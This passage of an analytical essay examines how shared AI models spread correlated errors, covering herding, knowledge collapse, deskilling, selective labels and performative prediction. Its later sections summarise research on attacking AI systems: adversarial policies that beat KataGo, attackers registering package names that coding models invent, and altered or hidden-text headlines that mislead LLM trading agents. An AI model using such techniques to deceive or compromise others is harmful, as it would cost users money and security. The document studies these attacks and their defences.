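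Cascades are also fragile, as Bikhchandani and colleagues point out, because so little evidence supports them. If the first two doctors chose A, a later doctor whose own evidence also favours A has three signals for it, giving odds of about 12.7 to 1. A published trial that favours B and is right 95% of the time gives odds of 19 to 1 for B, so it would change even her mind, and every later doctor would switch at once. It would also persuade a doctor whose own evidence agreed with the AI model, since her odds for A are about 13.2 to 1. Such a trial is a strong corrective force, but someone has to pay for it.

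A doctor in a cascade believes the common answer is probably right. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) describes managers who may follow the common answer even when they think it is probably wrong, because they care about their reputation for ability. Able managers tend to notice the same truths and so agree, while less able ones are guessing. An employer can therefore take agreement as a sign of ability, and will judge a manager who is wrong alone more harshly than one who is wrong along with everyone else. Economists call following others for this reason reputational herding.

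Suppose an analyst is 60% sure that her forecast is right and the consensus is wrong. With invented numbers for the effect on her career, being right alone is worth 3, being wrong alone is worth −10, being right with everyone is worth 1, and being wrong with everyone is worth −2. Her expected value is −2.2 if she publishes her own forecast and −0.8 if she publishes the consensus. She would need to be about 69% sure before disagreeing was better for her career.

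A shared AI model could strengthen this incentive, because people can know the common answer in advance and cite it afterwards. If a doctor overrides the software and the patient does badly, there is a record that she rejected its advice. An official who follows the model can tell an appeal panel that he used the approved tool, while one who departs from it has to justify his decision.

Analysts had a reputation for moving together before they had AI. Olson (2026), a Bloomberg Opinion columnist, worries that they will all listen to the same earnings call and use the same one or two models to interpret it. She quotes Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, who warned that investors' widespread use of generative AI could lead to herding, but neither she nor Barr offers measurements of this.

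In *AI, Opinion Ecosystems, and Finance*, Hirshleifer, Peng and colleagues (2025) used a detector to estimate how likely it was that AI had written posts about American companies on two websites between June 2022 and December 2024. On one of them, Seeking Alpha, editors review every article and authors earn money for their analysis. AI-written articles there were followed by a 10% fall in disagreement among commenters over the next ten days. The opinions in these articles also predicted the following week's returns, with no sign of a later reversal, so readers may have agreed because they had better information.

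On Reddit's WallStreetBets, where nobody reviews posts before publication, AI-written posts did not significantly reduce disagreement. But commenters tended to adopt the posts' mood, and trading volume and volatility rose afterwards. Hirshleifer and colleagues report associations, which may partly reflect when people choose to use AI. Seeking Alpha authors were 22% more likely to use AI for a company they hadn't covered in the previous six months, and used it more where there was less news and less analyst coverage. AI can add opinions on companies that had few before, but if the model is wrong about one of them, few people will have done the research that would reveal the error.

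### Whether people keep learning when advice is cheap

If people stop finding things out for themselves, models trained on their writing will eventually get worse too. Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, analyses this with Rogers' paradox, from the study of cultural evolution. In this paradox, copying spreads because it takes less effort than finding things out independently, until the population is no better off than if nobody had ever copied.

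In Le's model, being right about a fact is worth 1. People can find it out themselves at a cost of c, or ask an AI model trained on what people write. While the AI's accuracy is above 1 − c, asking it has the higher payoff, so more people ask. More of what they write then repeats the AI, and its accuracy falls as the world changes. When it falls below 1 − c, people go back to finding out for themselves. If c is 0.3, accuracy settles at 70%, and people are as well off as they would be without the AI.

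The loss of independent research therefore corrects itself only partly in this model. If 5% of facts change between one AI release and the next, about 12% of the training text has to come from people who found the answer themselves. That share rises to 32% if the AI always repeats the most common answer in its training data, because a new answer then has to appear more often than the old one before the AI states it.

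Two changes improve the outcome. If some people find research harder than others, those who find it hardest gain from the AI. If people can check an answer against reality at a cost of 0.05, and do their own research only when it is wrong, accuracy settles at about 93%. Le has tested these results in simulations but not with real users.

Le's model settles because people gain more from finding things out themselves when shared knowledge gets worse. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, assume the opposite. In their model, a good decision needs general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the case, such as this patient's symptoms. Someone who studies her own case also adds a little to everyone's general knowledge, but she has no selfish reason to care about that contribution. If an AI advises her on the case, she has less reason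 to study it. General knowledge then shrinks, because the world keeps changing and fewer people keep up. With less general knowledge, studying one's own case becomes less useful, so people study even less.

If a 1% fall in the benefit of studying reduces people's effort by less than 4%, this spiral stops and general knowledge settles at a lower level. If their effort falls by more than 4%, general knowledge can shrink to nothing, and it always does once the AI is accurate enough. People's welfare first rises and then falls as the AI becomes more accurate. The AI's advice in this model has no systematic bias, so people can lose the knowledge needed to correct a shared mistake before any such mistake exists.

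Acemoglu and colleagues show that better pooling of what people discover always helps. They also consider making AI advice less precise. The MIT Stone Center's summary of the paper describes a temporary moratorium on agentic AI followed by a permanent cap on its accuracy. This would give people worse advice now to protect knowledge later, a large sacrifice to justify with a theoretical model.

Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that each generation in the model consists of identical people who make one choice, with no overlap between old and young. She argues that including overlapping generations would change the stability results. Kallel (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, accepts that people harm others when they stop sharing what they learn, but thinks collapse is not guaranteed.

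People's incentive to do their own research depends largely on whether that research is worth more or less when others know less. In share trading it is worth more, as Grossman and Stiglitz showed. In medicine it may be worth less, because a doctor can hardly interpret a scan without what other doctors have learned. But Acemoglu and colleagues note that compulsory training limits how far doctors cut their effort.

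The evidence so far is partial. Kallel cites a 25% fall in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. Acemoglu and colleagues report that people also read and write less on Wikipedia in areas where ChatGPT is a good substitute. Fewer posts don't necessarily mean less knowledge, since Stack Overflow may have already answered many of the missing questions.

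In *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, Peterson argues that language models favour the centre of the range of views they were trained on, so heavy reliance on them could push out the rest. He calls this narrowing of the information people have access to "knowledge collapse". De Rooij and Biskjaer's meta-analysis of 19 studies, cited in *Doom Researching* (2026), found that AI use makes people's ideas more alike. The effect was small but stronger when the task limited the range of possible answers.

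One shared AI system may also do more harm than several specialised ones. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models AI systems that learn from people's beliefs and feed a summary back to them. In the model, systems trained on nearby or topic-specific data improved learning in every setting considered. Replacing them with a single global system worsened learning on at least one subject.

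### Whether skill declines with use

People also need to keep the ability to form an opinion without the AI. In Grossman and Stiglitz's formula, a loss of skill would act like a higher fee, because someone out of practice needs longer to reach the same answer. More error would then remain, even if the rewards for finding it stayed the same.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths that could become cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, studied colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. The doctors were experienced, so beginners failing to learn does not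 explain the drop.

A fall of about a fifth matters because these are the doctors who would notice what the AI misses. But the study was observational and covered only a few months, and the centres did more colonoscopies in the later period, so doctors may have been busier or more tired. It also measured how many patients had a growth detected, not whether doctors had become worse at finding the growths that the AI overlooks.

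Acemoglu and colleagues cite other evidence that points both ways. Kosmyna and co-authors found that people who wrote with ChatGPT were worse at remembering their own arguments and that their essays were more alike. In research by Brynjolfsson and co-authors, AI helped customer service agents by giving them background information on the customer's problem. AI that helps people understand a case may preserve more skill than AI that gives them the answer.

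### Whether forecasters took over the models' errors

Forecasters on the prediction platform Metaculus build up a track record, which gives them a reason to think for themselves. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Theodor Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate probabilities for 568 settled yes-or-no questions. The models' errors, measured as the forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), had an average pairwise correlation of 0.77. Leaving out questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training made little difference.

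Spiro concludes that the three models are in effect "a single oracle with noise". By the variance formula, three forecasters with a correlation of 0.77 carry about as much information as 1.2 independent ones, though Spiro puts the figure at 1.3. He compares this correlation with the 0.1 to 0.3 typical between human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research, not from the same questions.

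The 0.77 also overstates how much bias the models share, because every forecaster's error includes the same outcome. Two people who forecast a series of fair coin tosses should both say 50% every time. Their errors would then match perfectly, although neither is biased. If 40% of the events happened and two forecasters' guesses had a standard deviation of 0.3, their errors could have a correlation of 0.73 even if the guesses were unrelated to each other and to the outcome. The direction of the errors is better evidence of a shared bias. All three models overestimated the chance of a yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

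The Metaculus community was much more accurate than any of the models. Its Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, was 0.084, compared with 0.161 for the best model. A forecaster who always said 50% would score 0.25. But the community could follow the news, while the models saw only the question and a description of its background.

Spiro then tested whether the models had influenced the community. He took 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, and compared the last community forecast before 1 November with the first one after 1 February 2023. The forecasts had moved slightly towards the models' later answers, with a correlation of 0.20, but they had also moved towards the correct answer, as forecasts should when news comes in.

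After accounting for this, Spiro estimated that a gap of 10 percentage points between the community and the models moved the community about 0.2 points towards the models. The true effect could be from slightly negative to about 0.7 points. His test had only a 23% chance of finding a statistically significant result if the effect was the size he estimated, and he calculated that a reliable test would need about 500 questions.

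The timing also limits the result, because ChatGPT was only two months old in February 2023 and forecasters could not have consulted the later models that Spiro used to measure ChatGPT's influence. Metaculus forecasters are also unusually skilled, and their community forecast is a median, which might not move if a minority of them copied a chatbot. The study therefore provides little evidence about how people use AI today, and less about people who don't track how often they are right.

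Spiro's last test compared the community's biases with the models' across five subjects. For questions settled before ChatGPT's launch, the correlation was 0.87, and the community and the models both overestimated the chance of a yes on technology questions by about 25 percentage points. For questions settled after the launch, the correlation was −0.28, and the community slightly underestimated the chance of a yes on technology questions. Forecasters may have learned to correct for the models' optimism, but the later technology figure comes from only eight questions, and the overall change was not statistically significant.

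Spiro suggests that the models learned their biases from the same public writing that shaped the forecasters' views, and he worries that the models could make these biases harder to correct. A forecaster who is too optimistic about technology might change her mind after talking to a sceptical colleague, but a model with the same bias would reinforce her optimism.

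## How quickly outcomes reveal a mistake

Forecasters on Metaculus eventually find out whether each forecast was right, so they have a chance to notice a bias, whatever its source. Many people who rely on AI models don't get that chance. Outcome feedback, or information on how a decision turned out, can be a good signal because it doesn't depend on another model's opinion. How much bias it corrects depends on how soon it arrives, how many decisions it covers and whether the decision itself affected the outcome.

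### When experience teaches and when it misleads

In the early twentieth century, a New York doctor became known for diagnosing typhoid fever before anyone else could. He felt patients' tongues and predicted that they would fall ill, and he was always right because he was carrying the infection from one patient to the next on his hands. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) uses this story to illustrate what Hogarth calls a wicked learning environment, where feedback is poor, misleading or missing. In a kind environment, accurate and plentiful feedback links each outcome to the judgment behind it.

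Hogarth and colleagues compare the cases people learn from with the cases they later judge. In one of their examples, a manager hires people who score well on a test and never sees how the low scorers would have performed. If the people she hires also get excellent mentors, their success makes the test look better than it is. Hiring more people by the same rule won't correct her view of the test, because the evidence from each new hire is distorted in the same way. More cases help only when the mismatch between the two sets of cases is random.

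Kahneman had long studied errors of judgment, while the psychologist Gary Klein had studied skilled experts such as fire commanders. They expected to disagree about when to trust an expert's intuition, but *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) presents two conditions they agree on. The situation must contain reliable clues, and the expert must have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them. Some nurses in newborn intensive care units met both conditions and could detect dangerous infections before blood tests did. Financial and intelligence analysts may get good feedback on their short-term judgments, but feedback on their long-term ones is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". How confident an expert feels is a poor guide to whether the two conditions hold.

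These conditions affect who can catch a model's mistakes. Kahneman and Klein cite a 1992 review by James Shanteau, which found that livestock judges, test pilots and accountants had developed expertise, while court judges and people who select staff performed poorly. Courts and employers now use models for some of the same work. This may well reduce errors. Kahneman and Klein also cite an analysis of 136 studies in which mechanical predictions beat clinicians' judgments in 63 and did worse in only 8. But a recruiter whose experience never taught her to judge candidates well is unlikely to recognise the model's remaining errors. Kahneman and Klein add that people become less vigilant when an algorithm is in charge.

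Organisations can sometimes create a kind environment. Hogarth and Soyer let people watch simulated outcomes one after another, and their judgments of probability became quite accurate on problems that most people get wrong. A hospital could similarly train doctors on old cases with known outcomes, including cases that its model misjudged.

### How many cases it takes

Chance can hide a small bias even when feedback is clear. Suppose a treatment fails in 10% of patients when doctors choose it themselves and in 11% when they follow a shared model. With n patients in each group, the standard error of the difference, which measures how much it varies by chance, is

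√[(0.10 × 0.90 + 0.11 × 0.89)/n].

Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if it is larger than 1.96 standard errors, which happens only 5% of the time when there is no real difference. To have an 80% chance of passing that threshold, the real difference must be another 0.842 standard errors above it, or 2.802 in all. Setting 2.802 standard errors equal to 0.01 gives

n = 2.802² × 0.1879/0.01² ≈ 14,750.

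If a model raised the failure rate from 10% to 11%, an online service that assigned 30,000 users a day to two groups would have enough cases to detect the increase in a day. A clinic with 500 patients a year in each group would need about 30 years. If the model doubled the failure rate to 20%, the clinic would need about 200 patients in each group, which would take five months. Large errors therefore show up in outcomes much sooner than small ones, although a one-point increase would still mean 10,000 extra failures among a million patients.

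Some outcomes also take a long time to arrive. A lender can issue 14,750 three-year loans in a month but must wait three years to see how they all turn out. In the earlier recursion, with amplification of 0.10 and one unit of new bias a round, ten rounds without correction bring the bias to about 16, compared with 4.5 if corrections remove 30% each round.

Clinics that use the same model can detect its mistakes faster by pooling their records. A thousand clinics like this one would together have enough cases in 11 days, but they would still need patients whose doctors had not used the model for comparison.

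### When nobody is left to compare with

If every clinic adopts the model, doctors see 11% of treatments fail and have no group treated without the model, in which 10% would fail, for comparison. Comparing failure rates before and after adoption can mislead because other things change too. If better drugs cut failures by two points over the same years, the rate would fall from 10% to 9% and the model would look like an improvement, although the rate without it would have been 8%.

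As the comparison group shrinks, the test requires many more patients. With half the patients treated without the model, it requires about 29,500 in total. With 5% treated without it, the total rises to about 149,000, and with 1%, to about 714,000. The test requires at least 7,100 patients treated without the model, however many are treated with it. If only one clinic with 500 patients a year still worked without the model, reaching that number would take 14 years. Its patients might also be poorer or sicker than everyone else's, which would bias the result.

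A prediction is easier to check than a treatment because it doesn't need a comparison group. If a model predicts that 9% of freelancers will default and only 5% do, about 350 loans are enough to show the error, at the same levels of significance and power. This works only if the lender sees the outcomes and the prediction doesn't affect them.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

Records often contain outcomes for only some of the people a decision affected. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of bail. Courts learn whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge released them, so nobody knows whether the others would have returned. The "labels" are the recorded outcomes that researchers use to train and test models.

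D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes this problem at a company he advised, which made very small loans. When the loan officers and the model disagreed, the company could see who was right only if the officers had approved the loan, because rejected applicants had no repayment record.

Suppose the model would approve 150 applicants whom the officers rejected. The data don't show which of them would have repaid and which would have defaulted, so the model could be wrong about all 150, the officers could be wrong about all 150, or each could be wrong about some.

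A lender that approves too many people sees the defaults and becomes stricter, but a lender that rejects too many sees nothing unusual. Outcomes therefore correct a bias in favour of a group more readily than a bias against it. D'Amour notes that the two mistakes also tend to hurt different people, since the lender loses money on a bad loan, while a wrongful rejection mostly hurts the applicant.

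Researchers can partly fill the gap in outcomes by using differences between decision-makers, as in the method Lakkaraju and co-authors call contraction. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a stricter judge with similar cases releases 80. Researchers have the model pick the ten riskiest of the lenient judge's 90, then compare how many of the remaining 80 failed to return to court with how many of the strict judge's 80 did. They can observe the outcomes for all 90 because the lenient judge released them. If both judges followed the same model's advice, they would release much the same people, leaving few differences for the method to use.

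A randomised trial also depends on such differences, because some officers must work without the AI for comparison. D'Amour explains a result by Ben-Michael and co-authors about trials in which only some officers get AI advice. Suppose each group handles 1,000 similar applicants. The officers with advice approve 700, of whom 650 repay, and the others approve 600, of whom 560 repay. Nobody knows how many applicants would have repaid if approved, but random assignment makes that number about the same in both groups, so it cancels out when the groups are compared. The officers with advice therefore wrongly rejected about 90 fewer people (650 − 560) and wrongly approved 10 more (50 against 40).

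Monoculture removes these natural experiments. Suppose freelancers apply to all twenty lenders, and each lender independently rejects 60% of them. Almost every freelancer gets a loan, and her repayments can show that the lenders who rejected her were wrong. If all twenty lenders use the same model and cut-off, 60% of freelancers get no loan and so leave no repayment record.

Statistical corrections can't always make up for the missing records. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that standard adjustments often fail even when the data include everything the decision-makers knew. These adjustments typically give extra weight to recorded cases that resemble the missing ones, but if every lender rejected a certain kind of applicant, no similar cases were recorded. The paper proposes using experts' consistent decisions to fill the gaps. This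 is reasonable if the experts judged independently, but if they all consulted one model, the filled-in data would include that model's bias.

A lender could also approve a few hundred freelancers regardless of their scores. With 350 such loans, it would expect about 32 defaults if the model's 9% estimate were right and about 18 if the true rate were 5%. The lender would have to accept some extra losses, and competitors could use what it learned.

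### Predictions that change the outcome

Even complete records can mislead, because a prediction can influence the outcome it is supposed to predict. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls such predictions performative. In its example, a bank that thinks a borrower is risky charges her a high interest rate, which makes her more likely to default.

Suppose freelancers' default rate is 2% plus 0.6 times the model's prediction. If the model predicts 5%, 5% default and the prediction is correct. If it predicts 9%, 7.4% default. The model then seems only 1.6 points too high instead of 4, so the lender needs about 2,400 loans instead of 350 to detect the error.

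Retraining can still help here. The next model predicts 7.4%, which leads to 6.4% defaulting, and later models' predictions approach 5%. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if retraining it on the outcomes it produces gives the same model again. They prove that retraining converges to such a model if outcomes respond weakly enough to predictions and the measure of error meets certain conditions. If outcomes respond too strongly, retraining can fail to converge. With 1.1 in place of six tenths, the predictions would rise from 9% to 11.9%, then 15.1%, and keep climbing.

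Monoculture probably makes outcomes respond more strongly to predictions. If one lender in twenty overestimates a freelancer's risk and overcharges her, she can borrow elsewhere and her risk of default hardly changes. If all twenty do, she has to pay the higher rate, and her difficulty in paying it seems to confirm their estimate.

A stable model is not necessarily a good one. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin whose behaviour depends on the prediction. In a version with simple numbers, the coin lands heads 70% of the time when the prediction is 50%, and each percentage point added to the prediction raises that rate by 0.2 points. A prediction of 75% is stable, because the coin then lands heads exactly 75% of the time. But a prediction of 83.3% has a lower average squared error (0.183 instead of 0.188), because it makes the coin land heads 76.7% of the time, and a more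 lopsided coin is easier to predict. A lender that judged its model only by prediction error could likewise reduce that error by making borrowers' defaults more predictable, even if that harmed the borrowers.

*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case in which retraining converges to the model with the largest error, once the model's effect on outcomes is counted. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a broad class of algorithms that learn continuously also converge to stability. If models stabilize this readily, the fact that one has stopped changing is weak evidence that it is unbiased. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) reviews ways of reaching stability, including one that also protects underrepresented groups during retraining.

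Some predictions lead people to prevent the predicted outcome. If police send more officers to places where a model predicts crime, and this deters criminals, a correct prediction looks wrong. Developers who retrain the model on the lower crime figures could then make it worse.

### Where feedback is good and where it is poor

The table compares six kinds of decision. Its entries describe typical cases and are not measurements.

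| Decision | Delay | What people can see | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software tests | Seconds to hours | Every failure that the tests cover | The previous version of the program |
| Advertising | Hours to weeks | Clicks and purchases | Easy to create by showing some people a different advert |
| Lending | Months to years | Repayments by approved borrowers only | Lenders that use other models, if there are any |
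| Hiring | Months to years | Performance of the people hired, often as their managers judge it | Rare |
| Medical treatment | Hours to decades | Treated patients' health, which may have other causes | Randomised trials, or hospitals that treat differently |
| Public policy | Years to decades | Broad results that many other things affect | Sometimes regions that adopted the policy later |

People in one occupation can get good feedback on some tasks and bad feedback on others. Kahneman and Klein call the resulting uneven skill fractionated expertise, and give the example of auditors who judge accounts receivable well but may do much less well with signs of fraud. A programmer who uses AI to write code learns within seconds whether it passes the tests, but may not learn for years that it has a security flaw. If programmers at many companies use the same model, tests could quickly get rid of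 the shared mistakes they detect but leave shared security flaws in place.

Quick feedback can measure the wrong thing. Chatbot users can rate an answer within seconds, but they tend to prefer flattering answers. In medicine, even good evidence can take years to change what doctors do.

### A market with fast feedback

The freight simulation in *When Shippers Become Algorithms* shows both the effects and the limits of fast feedback on a shared preference. Fifty AI agents, acting for companies with goods to move, chose among twenty carriers every day for thirty days. The agents ran on small models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Each agent ranked three carriers, and its load went to the first one with room. Carriers that turned loads away raised their prices for the next day, and customers' reviews updated the carriers' ratings.

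On the first day, the three most popular carriers got 79% of first choices on average. In one case, 38 of the 50 agents chose the same carrier. Given the same set of carriers, models from all three companies most often chose the same one. By the last five days of the month, the three leading carriers' share had fallen to 42%, still more than twice the 18% that random choices would give.

The main cause was limited capacity. Popular carriers turned away extra loads on the same day, and those loads went to other carriers. When the researchers made prices respond more slowly, the original favourite lost its lead more slowly but ended up with about the same share. Higher prices therefore sped up the change more than they caused it. The average price rose from 0.53 to 0.96 per unit, and the gain from each shipment halved for the agents' companies.

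The overflow also solved a problem similar to selective labels. A carrier that nobody uses gets no reviews, so nobody learns whether it is good. One carrier was reliable 90% of the time, but four early reviews had given it a rating of only 0.25. Agents sent it 81 loads during the month, and its rating rose to 0.84. A credit model has no capacity limit, so the freelancers it rejects don't get a similar chance to show they are reliable.

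Better information about quality made no detectable difference to concentration. The leading carriers' final share was 46% when agents saw each carrier's true reliability, 46% with live ratings and 43% with ratings that never updated. With ten runs for each version, the experiment could have missed differences smaller than about 10 percentage points. Mixing the three companies' models reduced the share to 41%, but the drop was not statistically significant. Showing agents how much room each carrier had left reduced the share to 29% and doubled the companies' gains, because agents could avoid a full carrier before it turned them away.

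The researchers regard the first day's agreement as an upper limit because all the agents used the same prompt template, while real companies would build their systems differently. The agents lost nothing by choosing an unreliable carrier, because reliability affected only reviews, not whether goods arrived. The market corrected overcrowding, which the agents could see within a day. The simulation didn't test whether the market would also have corrected a shared mistake about which carriers lose or damage goods.

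## People who profit from a shared flaw

When a model's mistake would take years to show up in outcomes, people who profit from it may expose it sooner. A fraudster who learns that a credit model overrates a certain kind of applicant can send a thousand such applications. The lenders lose money, look for the cause, and repair or replace the model.

Finding a flaw costs about the same however many organisations use the model, but the profit from exploiting it grows with each one. Suppose a flaw costs 50,000 to find and brings in 5,000 from each lender that uses the model. A fraudster would lose 30,000 if four lenders used it, but gain 50,000 if twenty did. Widespread use of one model would therefore attract the people most likely to expose its flaws.

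Exploiting a shared flaw corrects it less directly than arbitrage corrects a price. An arbitrageur's purchases push a price towards fair value even if nobody knows why she is buying. A fraudster's profits don't fix the flaw, which disappears only if the victims notice their losses, trace them to the model and get it repaired. The fraudster also has an incentive to keep those losses small or disguise their cause.

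The direction of the bias matters, as it does with outcome feedback. Impostors can imitate applicants a credit model overrates, but nobody gains by pretending to be a freelancer it underrates.

### Gaming a single target

People can also exploit a model by gaming it, which means raising their score without becoming any better. Hedden and Raghavan discuss a theoretical model in which gaming works best when there is only one evaluation. Suppose coaching on one hiring algorithm's quirks raises an applicant's score by 10 points on that algorithm only, while a training course raises her score by 3 points on every algorithm. If all employers use that one algorithm, she will choose the coaching. If they all average it with four others, she will choose the course, because the coaching adds only 2 points and the course still adds 3.

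Using five separate hiring algorithms instead of one would not necessarily stop an applicant from gaming them, because she could still game one and apply to the employer that uses it. Hedden and Raghavan therefore conclude that the effect of monoculture on gaming depends on the setting. Gaming is also a poor way to expose a flaw, because the employer may never learn that it passed over a better applicant.

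### Go programs that lost to a weak player

In the board game Go, people who set out to exploit a flaw found one that ordinary users had missed. KataGo, a free Go program published in 2019, plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent solely to beat it. The opponent had access to the output of KataGo's neural network for any position, but not to the network's internal workings.

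Training the opponent took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won 97% of games when KataGo played at a superhuman setting. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched 10 million positions before each move, a search that can take more than an hour on a powerful home computer.

Yet the opponent was bad at Go and lost to amateurs. It won by leading KataGo to build a ring of stones that KataGo wrongly evaluated as safe. KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring. One of the researchers, an expert player, studied the games and used the same weakness without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and won even after giving it a nine-stone head start.

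Other programs had the same flaw, so switching from KataGo to one of them would not have avoided it. Without any further training, the opponent won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, both superhuman programs. These rates are low, but the opponent loses to amateurs and should win almost no games against such programs. People later used the same method to beat both programs and FineArt, made by the Chinese company Tencent.

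Many enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo for about three years, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited the weakness before. This is good evidence that exploiters can find what many users miss. But disclosure was unusually likely in this case, because a lost game is obvious and researchers gain by publishing what they find. Someone who had bet money on beating KataGo would have had a reason to keep the method secret.

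### How well the repairs held

KataGo's developers responded quickly, and from December 2022 they started 0.08% of its practice games from positions that contained the flaw. Eventually, the original opponent won none of 50 games against an updated version that searched only 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the opponent further, and it won 47% of games against the updated version at a much stronger setting.

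Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence over a longer period and added two others. One alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training the program to resist it. The other replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer.

| Defence | Games lost to earlier attacks | Games lost to a new attack, with 65,536 positions searched per move |
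|---|---|---|
| Practice on flawed positions | None | 56% |
| Nine rounds against new attackers | A few per cent | 42% |
| A different type of neural network | 2.5% | 78% |

Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the ring of stones. People found these variations no harder to handle than the original, but the programs did not carry over what they had learned from one to the next. The transformer's losses show that the original type of network did not cause the flaw. Tseng and colleagues suspect that it comes from training the programs by having them play against copies of themselves.

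The repairs did make attacks harder. A newly trained attacker beat the program from the nine-round defence in 81% of games when the program searched 512 positions per move, but in only 4% when it searched 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any one known attack took little computation compared with finding it. They suggest that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. For now, developers can fix the versions of the flaw that attackers have used, but new attackers can still find others.

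### Software packages that did not exist

Exploitation can also make a flaw harder to notice. Programmers build software from ready-made packages downloaded from public repositories where anyone can publish. AI models that write code sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. An attacker can publish harmful code under one of these invented names and wait for programmers to install it.

In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of code in Python and JavaScript. Of the 2.23 million packages the models named, 19.7% did not exist. The rate was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. The researchers then took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The same name came back all ten times for 43% of the prompts and never came back for 39%.

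This report counts the invented package names that a model repeated every time as bias, and those it never repeated as noise. Attackers have reason to register the repeated names, especially if many programmers use the same model, but can do little with a name that won't appear again. *PackMonitor* (2026) warns that attackers could query popular models on a large scale and collect the names those models invent most often.

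Until someone registers an invented package name, trying to install it fails within seconds, which exposes the mistake. Once an attacker registers the name, the installation succeeds and the programmer sees nothing wrong. The simplest check, comparing the name with a list of existing packages, also stops working. The attacker has removed the error message that would have exposed the flaw, contrary to the optimistic argument's assumption that exploiters make a flaw more visible.

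The researcher Bar Lanyado used the same opportunity to reveal the problem. Willison describes in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* how Lanyado put 2,500 coding questions to several models and noticed that one invented package name kept coming back. He published a harmless package under that name, and it was downloaded 30,000 times in three months. Some of these downloads may have been automatic, so the total doesn't show how many people were following a model's advice.

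A victim of a real attack might trace the damage to the package, and the repository could then delete it. But the model would keep recommending the name unless the victim also remembered where the recommendation came from and told the model's developer.

Developers can make models invent fewer package names. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested ways to do this in eight models without retraining them. Letting the models look up relevant information before answering cut the rate of invented Python packages from 24.7% to 11.5%. Of six other methods, three reduced the rate by less and three increased it. *PackMonitor* proposes checking package names as the model writes them, so that the model cannot produce one that doesn't exist. Neither approach would necessarily stop a model from recommending a name that an attacker had already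 registered.

### Losses that look like bad luck

Unlike a programmer whose computer is infected, investors may not realize that something has gone wrong, because they expect their returns to vary. Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026) tested this in *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, using a simulated trading system at the University of Liechtenstein. The system traded shares in ten large American companies by combining a price forecast with a language model's reading of news headlines. Over 14 months it made 19.2%, compared with 7.9% without the language model.

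The researchers then altered the headlines about one company on one day, in ways that human readers would not notice but that changed the text the model received. They reran the 14 months with the altered headlines, and repeated this for each company and each day with news. On average, replacing letters with lookalikes lowered the final return by 3.7 percentage points, and adding hidden text lowered it by 3.2. In the worst case, altered headlines about Tesla lowered it by 17.7 points.

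One wrong decision changed how much money the system had for later trades, so some of the variation was luck. In one case the altered headlines raised the return by 4.6 points, but the return fell in 77% of the tests with hidden text.

The trading system remained profitable on average, so its owner might never investigate. An owner who made 15.5% would have no way of knowing she could have made 19.2%. Even if she suspected a problem, she would struggle to tell a loss caused by a doctored headline from an ordinary bad trade.

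All ten language models tested were vulnerable to some extent, though OpenAI's o3 was much less so than the rest. An attack using lookalike letters changed o3's return by 0.5 points on average, compared with 3.9 for FinLLaMA, a model built for finance. But without any attack, FinLLaMA returned 19.5% and o3 returned 16.8%. Even if every change were a loss, an owner would do better with o3 only if the chance of such an attack during the 14 months was above about 79%. A trader who chose a model by its past returns would therefore tend to choose a vulnerable one.

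Rizvani and colleagues wrote a filter that stopped the lookalike letters they had used, but it doesn't cover every possible substitute. In September 2025 they warned the maintainers of three trading platforms that don't clean the text they collect. They also recommend that news suppliers keep each headline both as people see it and as software reads it. Unlike the trading results, a comparison of the two versions would provide an independent signal.

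False news that people can read is easier to expose, because the company concerned can deny it. Rizvani and colleagues mention the hacking of the Associated Press's Twitter account, which caused billions of dollars in losses. But an AI agent may trade before any denial. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) reports that invented stories misled a trading agent 62% of the time on average, across more than 10,000 simulated decisions on 15 stocks. The stories worked because they had the same marks of credibility as real news, so no filter that looks only at the text can separate the two. The paper recommends checking where a story came from and limiting the size of trades.

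### When the person misled has a reason to keep quiet

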